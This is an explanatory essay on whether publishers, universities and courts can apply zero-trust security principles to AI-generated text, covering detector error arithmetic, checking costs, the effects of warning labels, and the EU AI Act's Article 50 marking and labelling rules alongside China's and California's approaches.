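# Zero trust for AI-generated text: can publishers, universities and other institutions verify before they trust?

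## Zero trust in computer security and the arithmetic of imperfect checks

Zero trust is a computer security doctrine under which an organisation checks every request for access, regardless of where the request comes from or what the organisation approved earlier. The doctrine developed in corporate and government networks to protect databases and files. Since 2025 several writers have proposed treating text the same way. Language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, now produce fluent essays, articles and legal filings, and readers can seldom tell from the text who or what wrote them. Publishers, universities, courts and scientific conferences all receive text that they did not see being written. Whether they can verify it before trusting it depends on what they check and how often the check is wrong, and network security has a longer record on both points.

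### The perimeter model

For decades organisations protected their networks mainly at the edge. A firewall filtered traffic between the internal network and the internet, and anyone who got past it, by being in the building or by logging in, could reach much of what was inside. Security staff liked to say that a network should be like an M&M, with a hard shell and a soft middle. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, the US standard also known as NIST SP 800-207, compare this approach to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and everyone near the gates is then treated as safe.

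*BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) describes two weaknesses that Google saw in perimeter security. An intruder who breaches the perimeter has fairly easy access to the privileged internal network, and mobile devices and cloud services make the perimeter harder to enforce. Google responded by removing its privileged internal network and moving its corporate applications onto the open internet.

Some of the worst intruders already have legitimate access. Kindervag (2010), in *No More Chewy Centers*, a report for the research firm Forrester, built his case for zero trust around Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker at a company that supplied software to the three big US credit bureaus. Cummings had the clients' passwords because his job required them. A crime ring offered him $60 for each credit report, and he set up a laptop that downloaded the reports automatically. He left the job in 2000,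 but the downloads continued until 2002. The credit bureaus never noticed. Ford Motor Credit, one of their customers, discovered the theft after it looked into its bills and a run of identity-theft complaints. The US government estimated that the ring stole about 30,000 identities.

A larger case came in 2014 at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the US government's personnel files. An intruder logged in with a contractor's credentials, installed malware and built a back door while OPM was monitoring a different intruder. The *Cyber Aware Case Study* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) puts the loss at 4.2 million personnel files, 21.5 million background investigations and fingerprints for 5.6 million people. The first recommendation in the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) is to move federal security toward zero trust.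 But ODNI judged that a second login factor would have been enough to block the intruder's continued access, so the case is weaker evidence for the whole doctrine than that recommendation suggests.

### Kindervag's formulation and the seven tenets

Kindervag gave the doctrine its name. He complained that security products came with one port labelled "trusted" and another labelled "untrusted", and that companies had adopted the motto "trust but verify" while doing almost no verifying. He reversed the motto to "verify and never trust". He asked for secure access to every resource regardless of location, the fewest privileges each person needs, and inspection and logging of all traffic, including internal traffic.

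Ten years later Rose and colleagues turned this into a standard for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. They start from the assumption that an attacker is already on the network. Their seven tenets, in plain words:

1. Everything that stores data or provides a computing service is a resource to protect.
2. Every connection meets the same security requirements, whether it comes from a desk at headquarters or from a hotel.
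3. Access lasts for one session and covers only what the task needs. Approval for one resource does not carry over to another.
4. The decision depends on current facts, such as who is asking, from what device, at what hour and with what recent behaviour.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of its devices and treats none of them as safe by default.
6. Checking comes before access and goes on during it, so a user may have to log in again midway.
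7. The organisation collects as much as it can about devices, traffic and requests, and uses this to improve its rules.

Rose and colleagues call these an ideal that few organisations will meet in pure form.

### One request, from laptop to file

Suppose a clerk in a human resources department opens a colleague's personnel file from a company laptop. A program on the laptop, the agent, intercepts the request and sends it to the policy administrator, the software that sets up and closes connections. The administrator forwards it to the policy engine, which decides whether to allow it. The engine checks the clerk's identity and role, whether the laptop runs approved and updated software, the access requirements for the personnel database (such as a second login factor), and current reports of attacks. An organisation can configure the engine to refuse the request if any check fails, or to calculate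 a weighted score and compare it with a threshold for that resource. If the score falls short, the clerk may still be allowed to read the file but not to change it.

If the engine approves, it logs the decision, and the administrator sends connection details, such as a session key, to the agent and to a gateway in front of the database. The agent and the gateway form the enforcement point, which opens or blocks the connection. They set up an encrypted channel, and the file appears on the clerk's screen. The channel closes when she finishes, when the session times out, or when she fails to log in again when asked. The engine can also use her history to raise an alert, for example if she normally opens 20 to 30 records a day and suddenly opens more than 100, even though each request would be approved on its own.

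Rose and colleagues list several gaps in the scheme. An attacker who holds the clerk's credentials and her laptop may still read the employee database. In the early months, the system refuses requests that it should approve, until administrators have tuned the criteria. The tenets do not apply to anonymous members of the public, because an organisation cannot impose its policies on strangers. Another gap is too obvious to engineers to need listing. Zero trust controls who may open a personnel file but does not check that the file is accurate, so every check passes even if the file gives the wrong salary.

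Adoption of zero trust is slow even where it is official policy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed 22 civilian agencies in *Cybersecurity* (2026) and found that 17 had not fully addressed federal guidance in their zero trust plans. Officials cited shortages of staff and funding, among other reasons. Two weeks later, after a reported breach of the Air Force's cloud platform, Cloud One, experts said in Bernstein's *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (2026) that zero trust keeps changing and has no end state.

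### What one can check about a text

A text does not request access to anything, so anyone verifying it has to decide what to check. Suppose a health magazine receives an article claiming that a drug halves the risk of stroke. The editor can run an origin check, which tests whether a person or an AI system produced the text. She can run a content check by looking up the trial to see whether the claim is true, whoever or whatever wrote it. Or the magazine can have a responsibility rule, under which a named person answers for the article and faces a penalty if it proves false.

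An article's origin does not determine whether its claims are true. An origin check would pass an article in which a human author invented a trial and stop one in which a language model reported a real trial correctly. A responsibility rule relies on the author's fear of the penalty and does not check the claim before publication. It therefore works only on authors whom the magazine can identify and punish.

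Schnell (2026) documented how he wrote *Who Wrote This?* with help from GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model. The model proposed early structures and titles, suggested literature and generated parts of the early drafts. Schnell, a mathematical scientist, then checked the literature, corrected mathematical errors, rewrote most sections and took full responsibility for the result. The paper can't be classed simply as human or AI work, but readers can check its equations and know that Schnell is responsible for them.

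Origin is also more complicated than it looks. Schnell separates attribution (what kind of source best explains the words) from authentication (what connects the work to a particular person) and compliance (whether the writer kept to the permitted conditions). A student may clearly be the author of an essay and still have used forbidden help. Going from "this passage resembles machine text" to "this student broke the rules" takes several steps, each needing its own evidence.

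Cryptography helps with part of this. Under the C2PA standard, a file can carry cryptographically signed metadata that records its origin. According to C2PA's explainer, a valid signature shows that the record is well-formed, that nobody has tampered with it and that the signer is on a known trust list, but not that the record is true. Kindervag made much the same objection to network identity in 2010, when he pointed out that a data packet carries only an assertion about its sender, which may be forged.

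Our imaginary clerk was easy to check because her employer had issued her credentials. Most texts arrive without credentials, from people the recipient has never met, which is close to the situation Rose and colleagues exclude from their tenets. An origin check then has to infer the source from the words, and some of its inferences will be wrong.

### What a flag is worth

The two common tools for identifying AI-generated text are watermarks and style detectors. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that the holder of a secret key can detect. A style detector has no key and estimates from the wording alone whether a text is AI-generated. Both will flag some human texts and miss some AI texts.

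The detection rate, *s*, is the share of AI texts that the check flags. The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of human texts that it flags. The base rate, *p*, is the share of AI texts among all the texts checked, so it depends on the texts and not on the tool. An editor with a flagged text wants to know how likely it is that the text is AI, which is a fourth quantity.

To get there, take *N* texts. Of these, *p·N* are AI, and the check flags *s·p·N* of them. The other (1 − *p*)·*N* are human, and the check flags *f*·(1 − *p*)·*N* of those. *N* cancels, and the share of flagged texts that really are AI comes to

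*s·p* / (*s·p* + *f*·(1 − *p*))

which is Bayes' theorem for a yes-or-no test. Here is the result for 10,000 texts and a check with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| Base rate | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are right | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 50 | 4,050 | 99% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 800 | 90 | 890 | 90% | 200 |
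| 1% | 80 | 99 | 179 | 45% | 20 |

The tool is the same in every row. When one text in ten is AI-generated, nine flags in ten are correct, and the tool misses 200 AI-generated texts. When one text in a hundred is AI-generated, a flagged text is more likely to be human-written than AI-generated.

A shortcut is to multiply the odds that a text is AI before a flag by *s/f*, which gives the odds after it. For this check *s/f* is 80, so at a base rate of 1%, odds of 1 to 99 become 80 to 99. At that base rate, cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the share of correct flags from 45% to 89%, while raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% raises it only to 50%. Schnell's own example is a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. It catches more than the check in the table, but its ratio is only 19, so at a base rate of 1% about 16% of its flags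 are right.

Security engineers ran into this problem long before universities did. In a *living-off-the-land* attack, an intruder uses a computer's own legitimate tools. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a system that searches typed commands for such attacks. Malicious commands are so rare that the system produced far more false alarms than its makers expected. Tightening it to reduce false alarms risks missing more real attacks.

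In practice, all the numbers that go into the formula are uncertain. The false positive rate is the easiest to pin down. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) measured it on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, which is a very clean test. The same study could not estimate how many AI essays its detectors missed, since nobody knew which applicants had used AI. A rate measured on one kind of text also may not hold for another. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its detectors' thresholds to give 1% false positives on benchmark text and then got higher rates on web pages, though its method of counting overstates them somewhat. If the true false positive rate is 2% instead of 1%, the 90% in the middle row of the table drops to 82%, and the 45% below it drops to 29%.

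The base rate, the share of texts written by AI, is the hardest of these figures to establish, because it is what an institution wants to find out and it can differ between two courses in the same department. A detector that displays "98% AI" may or may not have assumed a base rate. As Schnell points out, the figure could equally be a rescaled model score or the fraction of sentences that look machine-made.

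Checking everything, as zero trust requires, also makes false positives accumulate. A student who submits 40 honest pieces of work over a degree, each checked at a 1% false positive rate, has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. They probably are not, because a person whose writing resembles a model's in one piece will tend to write that way in others. Fewer students would then be falsely flagged than this calculation suggests, but some would be flagged repeatedly. The admissions study showed a milder form of this accumulation, with higher false positive rates per applicant than per essay, because each applicant submitted several essays.

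## Proposals to apply zero trust to text

An institution that checks every text with an imperfect tool will wrongly flag some honest writers, so it matters what the check is meant to find. Most people who have proposed zero trust for text come from the security industry, and they mean quite different things by it.

### What each proposal would check

The earliest proposal is only partly about AI. In *Restoring trust online*, an article for the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in January 2025, Okmanas, a co-founder of the cybersecurity company Nord Security, complains that people online rely on sources that feel familiar instead of verifying what they read. He thinks existing remedies fall short. Community Notes, which lets users of X (formerly Twitter) annotate misleading posts, reveals too little about who contributes and how some notes become prominent, he says, and Wikipedia's volunteers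 fix blatant falsehoods quickly but pay less attention to obscure topics. He wants an independent third party to run a knowledge base of validated facts that news sites and social networks could consult. Human experts would set the standards without judging each item, and AI models trained on approved facts would flag claims that conflict with them. A blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold jointly so that nobody can rewrite it alone, would record who verified each claim, when and by what standard.

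This is a content check, and it would work best on older news. A model that compares claims with approved facts can catch an article that misreports a well-known drug trial, but it may also flag a correct report of a new trial with a surprising result. The blockchain protects the record of each verification from tampering, even if the verification was mistaken. A knowledge base that every platform accepts would also be a large trusted zone, the kind Kindervag wanted to get rid of.

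The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) predicted in January that half of all organisations will adopt zero-trust data governance by 2028. It is mainly concerned with the origin of data because it worries about model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models stop reflecting reality. It tells organisations to put someone in charge of AI governance, to identify and tag AI-generated data, and to keep metadata that triggers an alert when data goes stale. The survey figure it cites, that 84% of respondents expect their companies to spend more on generative AI in 2026, is weak support for a forecast about data governance. Still, checking origin is a reasonable way to guard against model collapse, since a company assembling training data may want to leave out AI text even when it is accurate.

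Steffen (2026) takes nearly the opposite view in *What Zero Trust Can Teach Us About AI Watermarks*. He wrote it for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in August, soon after Anthropic announced that it would watermark text from its Claude models. Steffen compares a watermark to a building badge, which can be cloned, removed or never issued. He would keep it as one clue among several. His main questions are whether the text is accurate, cites something real and holds up when the reader checks it, and they apply equally to human and machine writing. In *The Issues Around Watermarking AI Generated Text* (2026), an earlier post on the blog of his employer, EMA, he describes a colleague, an excellent writer, whose prose constantly gets flagged as AI.

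Steffen's questions suit a magazine editor better than an examiner. A student can submit an essay that is accurate, cites real sources and passes every check but isn't the student's own work.

Vendors also use the phrase "zero trust" to sell origin checks. The American Marketing Association's *Combating AI-Generated Hoaxes* advertises a guide by Copyleaks, which sells AI detection software, to a "zero-trust editorial workflow" that relies on automated detection to verify each item before publication. In TechRadar's *Fostering trust in the age of misinformation, disinformation, and malinformation*, Tony Fergusson of the network security company Zscaler instead wants a record of origin to travel with each piece of content through standards such as C2PA. He compares this to the padlock in a web browser, which also suggests a limit of provenance, since a fraudulent shop can have a padlock too.

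Xavier (2025), in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*, applies zero trust to voices, images and video. His main remedy is to confirm any sensitive request through a separate channel, such as by calling a number already on file. He describes a 2024 fraud in Hong Kong in which the victim approved transfers of about $25.6 million after a video conference where all the other participants were deepfakes. A phone call would work just as well against a forged email, but it is a way to check who is making a request, so it doesn't help with an anonymous article whose author nobody can call.

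### Which of the tenets carry over

Rose and colleagues wrote their seven tenets for networks, and some survive the move to text better than others.

| Tenet | Does it carry over to text? |
|---|---|
| Treat all data and services as resources to protect | Partly. What needs protecting is the decision that rests on the text, such as a grade or a court ruling. |
| Apply the same requirements everywhere | Yes. An editor can check a famous professor's claims as strictly as a stranger's. |
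| Grant access for one session and one task | Yes. An article that is good enough for a staff newsletter needs a fresh check before a doctor relies on it. |
| Decide on current facts about the requester and device | Mostly no. Plain text arrives without a login, a device or a history. |
| Monitor the organisation's own devices | Only in-house, for example for the AI tools that staff use. |
| Check before access and during it | Half. An editor can check before publication, but she cannot make readers forget what they have read. |
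| Collect information and improve the rules | Yes. A log of errors by source shows which sources need more checking. |

The tenets that fail when applied to text are the ones that depend on knowing the requester. A network user holds a secret key, so the gateway can authenticate them with a calculation that takes a fraction of a second, and a forger without the key has practically no chance of passing. The organisation also controls the only route to the file.

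Text has no gate where it must be verified, and copying a passage leaves behind any signed metadata that could help verify its origin. According to the United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*, Anthropic attaches signed metadata only to the files Claude generates, while generated text gets a watermark. An author could sign a text with a personal key, but the signature would only show who signed it, not whether she wrote it or pasted it from a chatbot.

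Identity is also more useful for controlling access to a network than for checking text. A person's role helps determine whether they may open a file, but it doesn't make their claims true.

### The problem with distrusting only AI text

Suppose a magazine decides to verify all AI text before printing it and to treat human text as it always has. The editor must first find out which texts are AI, and for submissions from strangers this requires an origin check. If she runs the earlier check (80% detection rate, 1% false positive rate) on 10,000 submissions, 1,000 of them AI, it will miss 200 AI texts. Those texts will skip verification, along with 8,910 human texts, including any that their authors made up.

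The AI texts that escape detection will often be the ones whose senders tried hardest to avoid it. Waters (2026) reports in *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* that extensive editing can make Claude's watermark harder to detect, and that Anthropic warns readers not to assume that a text without a detectable watermark is human. If the editor follows that advice, she has to verify the unflagged texts as well, and the origin check no longer decides which texts she verifies. Her rule therefore either depends on an error-prone origin check or becomes distrust of all text.

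Steffen's badge comparison obscures a difference between zero trust and watermark checks. Zero trust refuses any request without valid credentials, so an intruder has a reason to get a badge. An editor who looks for watermarks accepts any text without one, so someone passing off AI text as their own has a reason to remove the watermark.

Asking authors to declare their use of AI doesn't solve the problem either, because those who declare it get extra scrutiny that those who lie avoid. Steffen expects penalties for AI use to have much the same effect, with determined people getting around them while others suffer.

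This circularity disappears when an institution produces the text itself. A bank that uses an AI model to summarise loan files knows where every summary came from and can tag each one on creation. Gartner's advice on tagging makes good sense for such data, but much less for text scraped from the web. For text from elsewhere, an origin check can still indicate how likely the text is to be wrong. Its usefulness depends on how much harm errors do and how much work the checks take.

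### When a check is worth its cost

Let *q* be the chance that a text contains a serious error, *H* the harm if someone relies on it, and *c* the cost of a check that catches the error. Relying on the text unchecked costs *q·H* on average, and checking it costs *c*. So it pays to check when

*q·H* > *c*

or, put another way, when *q* is greater than *c/H*.

Suppose an error in the article about the stroke drug would do $50,000 of harm, and looking up the trial would take an hour of the editor's time, worth $40. Checking is worthwhile if more than one such article in 1,250 is wrong. She can't be sure that any author, human or machine, is that reliable, so she should check no matter who wrote it. Now suppose an error in a museum's opening hours would cost a reader $20, and a phone call to check them would cost $5. The call is worthwhile only if more than a quarter of such listings are wrong.

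Suppose 2% of human articles and 10% of AI articles contain a serious error, and a check costs $40. The editor should then check human articles when an error would cause more than $2,000 of harm, and AI articles when it would cause more than $400. Knowing an article's origin changes her decision only when the harm is between those two amounts. The table shows the average cost per article when the harm is $1,000 and one article in ten is AI-generated.

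| What the editor checks | Cost of checks | Cost of errors | Total per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $28.00 | $28.00 |
| Everything | $40.00 | $0 | $40.00 |
| Articles that the 80%/1% detector flags | $3.56 | $19.82 | $23.38 |
| All AI articles, if she could identify them perfectly | $4.00 | $18.00 | $22.00 |

The detector saves about $4.60 an article, not counting its own price. A false positive costs the magazine $40 of the editor's time and, at worst, delays the author briefly. It would harm the author far more if the editor treated the flag as proof of misconduct.

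The rule also explains why "always verify" is good advice in a network, where each automated check costs a tiny fraction of a cent and almost any risk justifies it. Even so, Rose and colleagues want continual rechecking to balance security against availability, usability and cost. If Xavier's phone call costs $5 and the transfer is $25.6 million, the call is worth making even if only one such request in five million is fraudulent. Checking whether a text is true usually takes a person's time, so it is harder to decide when to check.

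An editor can also reject a text without checking it. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), a paper on verifying the reasoning of language models, proves that the best policy then has two thresholds. A cheap check gives each answer a score, which can be read as the probability that the answer is right. The user accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores and pays for a thorough check only in between. Suppose the magazine loses $1,000 by printing a wrong article and $200 by turning away a good one, and a thorough check still costs $40. The editor should accept articles that score above 96%, reject those below 20% and thoroughly check the rest. This works only if the scores are accurate, which is hard to achieve with a cheap check.

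Making checking cheaper helps. *The Checking Problem* (2026), about AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool is worthwhile even with full review if checking its output costs much less than producing it, as with extracting fields from a form. In work that calls for judgement, checking can cost nearly as much as deciding, in which case the tool isn't worthwhile. The paper suggests asking vendors whether their tool can signal when it is wrong and whether a reviewer can trace its citations. It also recommends running the same input three times and checking that the cited passages exist, both of which cost almost nothing.

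The rule treats each text separately, but readers have limited time and patience. *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) simulated 200 readers who saw lists of answers, half of them AI-generated, and could accept, verify or discard each one. Readers whose effort was limited verified 34.5% of the answers, against 70.2% for readers with no limit. Once they reached the limit, they accepted answers they would have preferred to verify. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, including that 94% of human medical answers and 71% of AI ones are correct, so they aren't measurements of real readers. But they illustrate why an institution with too few checkers should start with the texts where *q·H* is largest relative to the effort the check takes.

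### Every check relies on someone

The editor who looks up the stroke trial trusts the journal, which trusted the researchers, who trusted their laboratory. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that nobody can escape relying on others in this way. He believed many things without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car's carburettor needed rebuilding, and he thought that "intellect is too small and life too short" to collect it all.

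Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years making and improving equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data, and many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper came about. A layperson can check an expert by asking other experts, but Hardwig points out that she is then relying on more people. If she insisted on judging everything for herself, she would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. "Never trust" is therefore bad advice if taken literally.

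The philosopher O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, made a similar point about institutions. Elaborate measures to stop people betraying trust must in the end rest on trust, because someone has to audit the auditors. She also thought that audits distort the work they measure, because auditors choose indicators that are easy to measure and professionals then work towards them, as when a school picks the exam board with the easier papers. A style detector's percentage is also a very easy indicator to measure.

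A defender of zero trust can accept most of this. Rose and colleagues write that uncertainty can't be eliminated, and they aim to shrink the zones where a network takes trust for granted. The clerk's employer still has to trust its policy engine and whoever issues her credentials, but it can log and inspect both. The equivalent for text is to trust a trial register, a court's own database or a named person who is accountable for errors, rather than fluent prose. Outsiders can audit a register by sampling its entries and tracing them to their sources.

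This reply works well when there is a record to consult. An editor weighing an argument or a medical judgement has to ask another expert, which only adds another person she has to trust. But Hardwig also says that a chain of authority must end with someone who has the evidence, and she can look for that person. When a language model invents a citation, nobody at the end of the chain did the work, and she can often discover this by trying to find the source.

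### What warnings do to belief in true information

Institutions that tell people to distrust text may also make them distrust true text. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested this in 2022 on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each participant saw two posts on a mock Facebook page. The posts contained fact-checks, tips for spotting false or biased news, news coverage of misinformation or, for a control group, none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims.

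Most of the interventions made Americans less likely to believe false claims, and most also made them more sceptical of true ones. Fact-checks that focused on who had made a false claim lowered ratings of false claims by 0.35 points and of true claims by 0.11. If both changes count equally, these fact-checks do more good than harm only for readers who see false claims more than about 23% of the time. Hoes and colleagues think that most people see far less misinformation than that.

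The results differ by type of warning. News coverage of misinformation increased scepticism towards true claims in both the United States and Poland, and one version made Poles worse at telling true claims from false ones. Simple tips for spotting fake news, the closest to a general warning, had no significant effect on scepticism in either country. Only the fact-checks helped people tell true from false, and only in the United States. No effect was significant in Hong Kong. A week later all the effects in the United States had disappeared, though we can learn little from a single exposure about a warning that staff or students see every day.

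Those experiments did not involve AI. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a disclaimer stating that ChatGPT had generated an article. Randomly chosen participants saw the disclaimer at the bottom of the article, and it lowered their confidence in the article's accuracy. It had limited effects on the other outcomes, which included support for universal basic income and concern about misinformation in online news. This is mildly reassuring, since the distrust seems to have been mostly confined to the labelled text.

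*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested labels on AI-generated images. Participants were less likely to believe true claims that appeared with a labelled AI image, and the labels made them more susceptible to misinformation that didn't use AI images. The paper suggests that people with limited attention may shift their vigilance from ordinary falsehoods to AI-generated ones. If readers treat text the same way, marking AI text will make them trust unmarked text more, including AI text whose mark someone has removed.

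## Laws that require AI text to be marked

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has required AI companies to mark the text their systems generate. Marking in Europe was largely voluntary before then. The marks provide some of the evidence of origin that plain text normally lacks. Under a separate rule in the same article, publishers don't have to disclose a text's origin if a person has checked it and someone takes responsibility for it.

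### Marks for machines and labels for readers

The European Commission's *Article 50*, an online edition of the provision as amended by July 2026, has two paragraphs about text. Paragraph 2 applies to providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They must mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-generated, and their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Paragraph 4 applies to deployers, the organisations and professionals who use AI systems in their work. A deployer who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must tell readers that AI generated it.

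The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission, the EU's executive, interprets these paragraphs, but they do not bind the courts. Under the guidelines, source code and very short outputs such as captions need no mark. Spelling corrections and AI translations do not need one either, because they do not change the meaning. Summaries need a mark, as do paraphrases that change the style, structure and meaning of the original. If an author writes an article in Polish about an invented drug trial and has a chatbot translate it into English, the translation can therefore lawfully go unmarked.

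If the health magazine's own staff generate the stroke drug article with a chatbot, the magazine is the deployer, and paragraph 4 applies because public health is a matter of public interest. If a stranger sends in the same article, the Commission does not count the magazine as a deployer, since those who merely receive or pass on AI text had no authority over how the author used AI. Any duty to disclose then rests with the author, and the editor can't tell from the text whether the author has ignored it. The Commission only encourages the editor to inform readers.

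The duty to disclose does not cover private use, and the Commission gives students who write their homework with AI as an example. The provider must still mark the text, so a university may find a watermark in an essay even though the Act did not require the student to disclose anything. The student may still have broken the university's own rules.

### A named person in place of a label

Paragraph 4 exempts a publisher from labelling AI text if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission interprets both conditions fairly strictly. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, which means checking the facts at a minimum. Checking only grammar or having another AI system review the text is not enough. The exemption lapses if the editor approves the article and then has a chatbot rework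 it substantially. The responsible party must carry ultimate legal responsibility for publication, and readers should be able to find its contact details easily.

Under the exemption, a magazine can publish an AI article about the stroke drug without a label if the editor has looked up the trial and the magazine takes responsibility for the article. This seems sensible, since a reader deciding whether to take the drug needs to know that the trial exists more than she needs to know who drafted the article. Publishers who follow the rule must label only AI text that hasn't been properly checked or that nobody takes responsibility for, although they may label more. A compulsory label will therefore come close to telling readers how trustworthy a text is, although Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues write in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide to complying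 with Article 50, that labels aren't meant to do this.

The rule also affects publishers differently depending on how much they publish. Checking costs our magazine $40 an article. At that rate, a website that posts 500 AI articles a day would have to spend $20,000 a day to qualify for the exemption, so its realistic choices are to label everything or break the law. A magazine that already checks its articles gets the exemption at almost no extra cost.

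Bontcheva and colleagues ask organisations outside the media to name the person responsible and describe the staff and procedures they use for review, but not to document the review of any particular article. Established media companies can rely on their existing editorial standards. A regulator who suspected that nobody had read an article would therefore have little evidence to challenge a publisher who said somebody had. Publishers have a reason to make that claim, because readers tend to trust labelled text less. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) cites Cambridge researcher Walter Pasquarelli, who points to evidence that engagement with media drops significantly once people know that it is AI-generated.

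Detection tools help a regulator only partly here. The exemption frees the publisher from labelling reviewed text, but the AI provider must still mark it, so a carefully checked article may lawfully carry a watermark and no label. A regulator who finds the watermark has grounds to ask who reviewed the article, but hasn't yet found a breach. If a person wrote the article, Article 50 requires neither a label nor a review, even if nobody checked it.

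### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice fills a gap in Article 50, which does not specify a marking method. Six independent experts drafted the code between September 2025 and June 2026, and the European Commission published it on 10 June 2026. More than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments took part, according to the Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

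A provider's duties depend on the form and length of the text. A Word document, a PDF or another file that can hold metadata needs both signed metadata and a watermark. Text in a chat window can't hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, needs no watermark, because current methods can't mark it with even basic reliability. This exempts most product reviews, social media posts and short emails. Longer text needs a watermark even where detection is still unreliable.

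Critics argued in August that a watermark must make the writing worse because it influences the model's choice of words. According to Uuk's summary, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts and that the drafters discussed the 200-token threshold with the major providers.

Providers may also log their output, keeping a copy of what the system wrote and comparing suspicious texts with it. Logging would be very good at catching passages that someone pasted unchanged. But because the provider would have to store what its users generate, Bontcheva and colleagues make logging optional and require that users control what the provider stores and for how long. Logging alone does not satisfy the Code.

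People need a detector to read a mark, so providers must offer one for every kind of mark they use. Detection is normally free, but providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use, except by regulators, journalists, fact-checkers or educational institutions. For watermarks in free-form text, providers may restrict access to verified experts, because a weak result could mislead a layperson. An editor would probably qualify, but an author whose article she rejected might not. Anyone who runs a check can ask for a digitally signed copy of the result, with a timestamp and a fingerprint of the text, which would be useful in a dispute.

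The Code sets no maximum error rate. Providers must show "low error rates" on varied samples, using their own benchmarks until common ones exist. The lack of a limit is a serious omission, because a user who doesn't know a detector's false positive rate can't judge how much to trust its flags.

Each provider has its own watermark, so an editor with an anonymous article would have to try every provider's detector. If ten detectors each wrongly flagged 0.1% of human texts, together they would wrongly flag about 1% of them, assuming independent errors. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for instance through a shared detector or a public signal in the text that points to the right one.

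Style detectors, which Bontcheva and colleagues call forensic detection, are optional. The drafters did not consider them mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026 and 266 by 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed as providers. The list of deployers includes the European Court of Auditors, the National Bank of Romania and some Greek and Lithuanian news sites. It also lists seven offices of the advertising agency McCann separately, so the total somewhat overstates the number of separate organisations.

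xAI, Amazon, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on the November list. That is lawful, because the Code is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as adequate, and a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that its marking is good enough. It can expect more requests for information from regulators.

### Dates, fines and enforcement

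Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Only systems already on the market before then had a grace period for marking, which ended on 2 December, and publishers had none for labels. AI text published before August needs no label, but a publisher that generated an article in July and posted it in September had to label it or qualify for the exemption. The web will therefore hold a large stock of older AI text without marks.

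The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could face a fine of up to €3 billion, and a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could face up to €300,000.

National authorities will do most of the enforcing, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), published the day the grace period ended, that Poland was the first to set one up. The Polish office, which is part of the digital ministry, began work on 28 October and can inspect companies, order corrections, shut systems down and impose fines. The report gives the maximum fines but no example of a company that has paid one.

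Poland's office will have little authority over the best-known chatbots. When one company supplies both the model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Commission's AI Office supervises the marking. National authorities supervise companies that build products on someone else's model and most publishers that have to label text. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may file a complaint, and national authorities can also act on their own initiative.

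### China and California

China's rules are about a year older and demand much more of platforms. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with three other agencies, took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must add a visible label to generated text and a hidden one to the metadata of files. Platforms that publish users' posts must check the metadata. If a platform finds the hidden label, it tells readers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no label but the user has declared using AI, it tells readers that the content may be AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects traces of AI, it tags the post as suspected AI content.

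In the EU, a platform that only hosts other people's text has no duty under Article 50, and the Commission only encourages it to preserve marks. Unlike the EU, China also requires ordinary users to declare the AI content they post. The Chinese approach covers more text, but when plain text has no metadata or declaration, the platform has to guess from the wording. Where AI posts are rare, many of the posts tagged "suspected" will be by human writers. A wrong tag is public, though it harms a writer less than a misconduct charge would.

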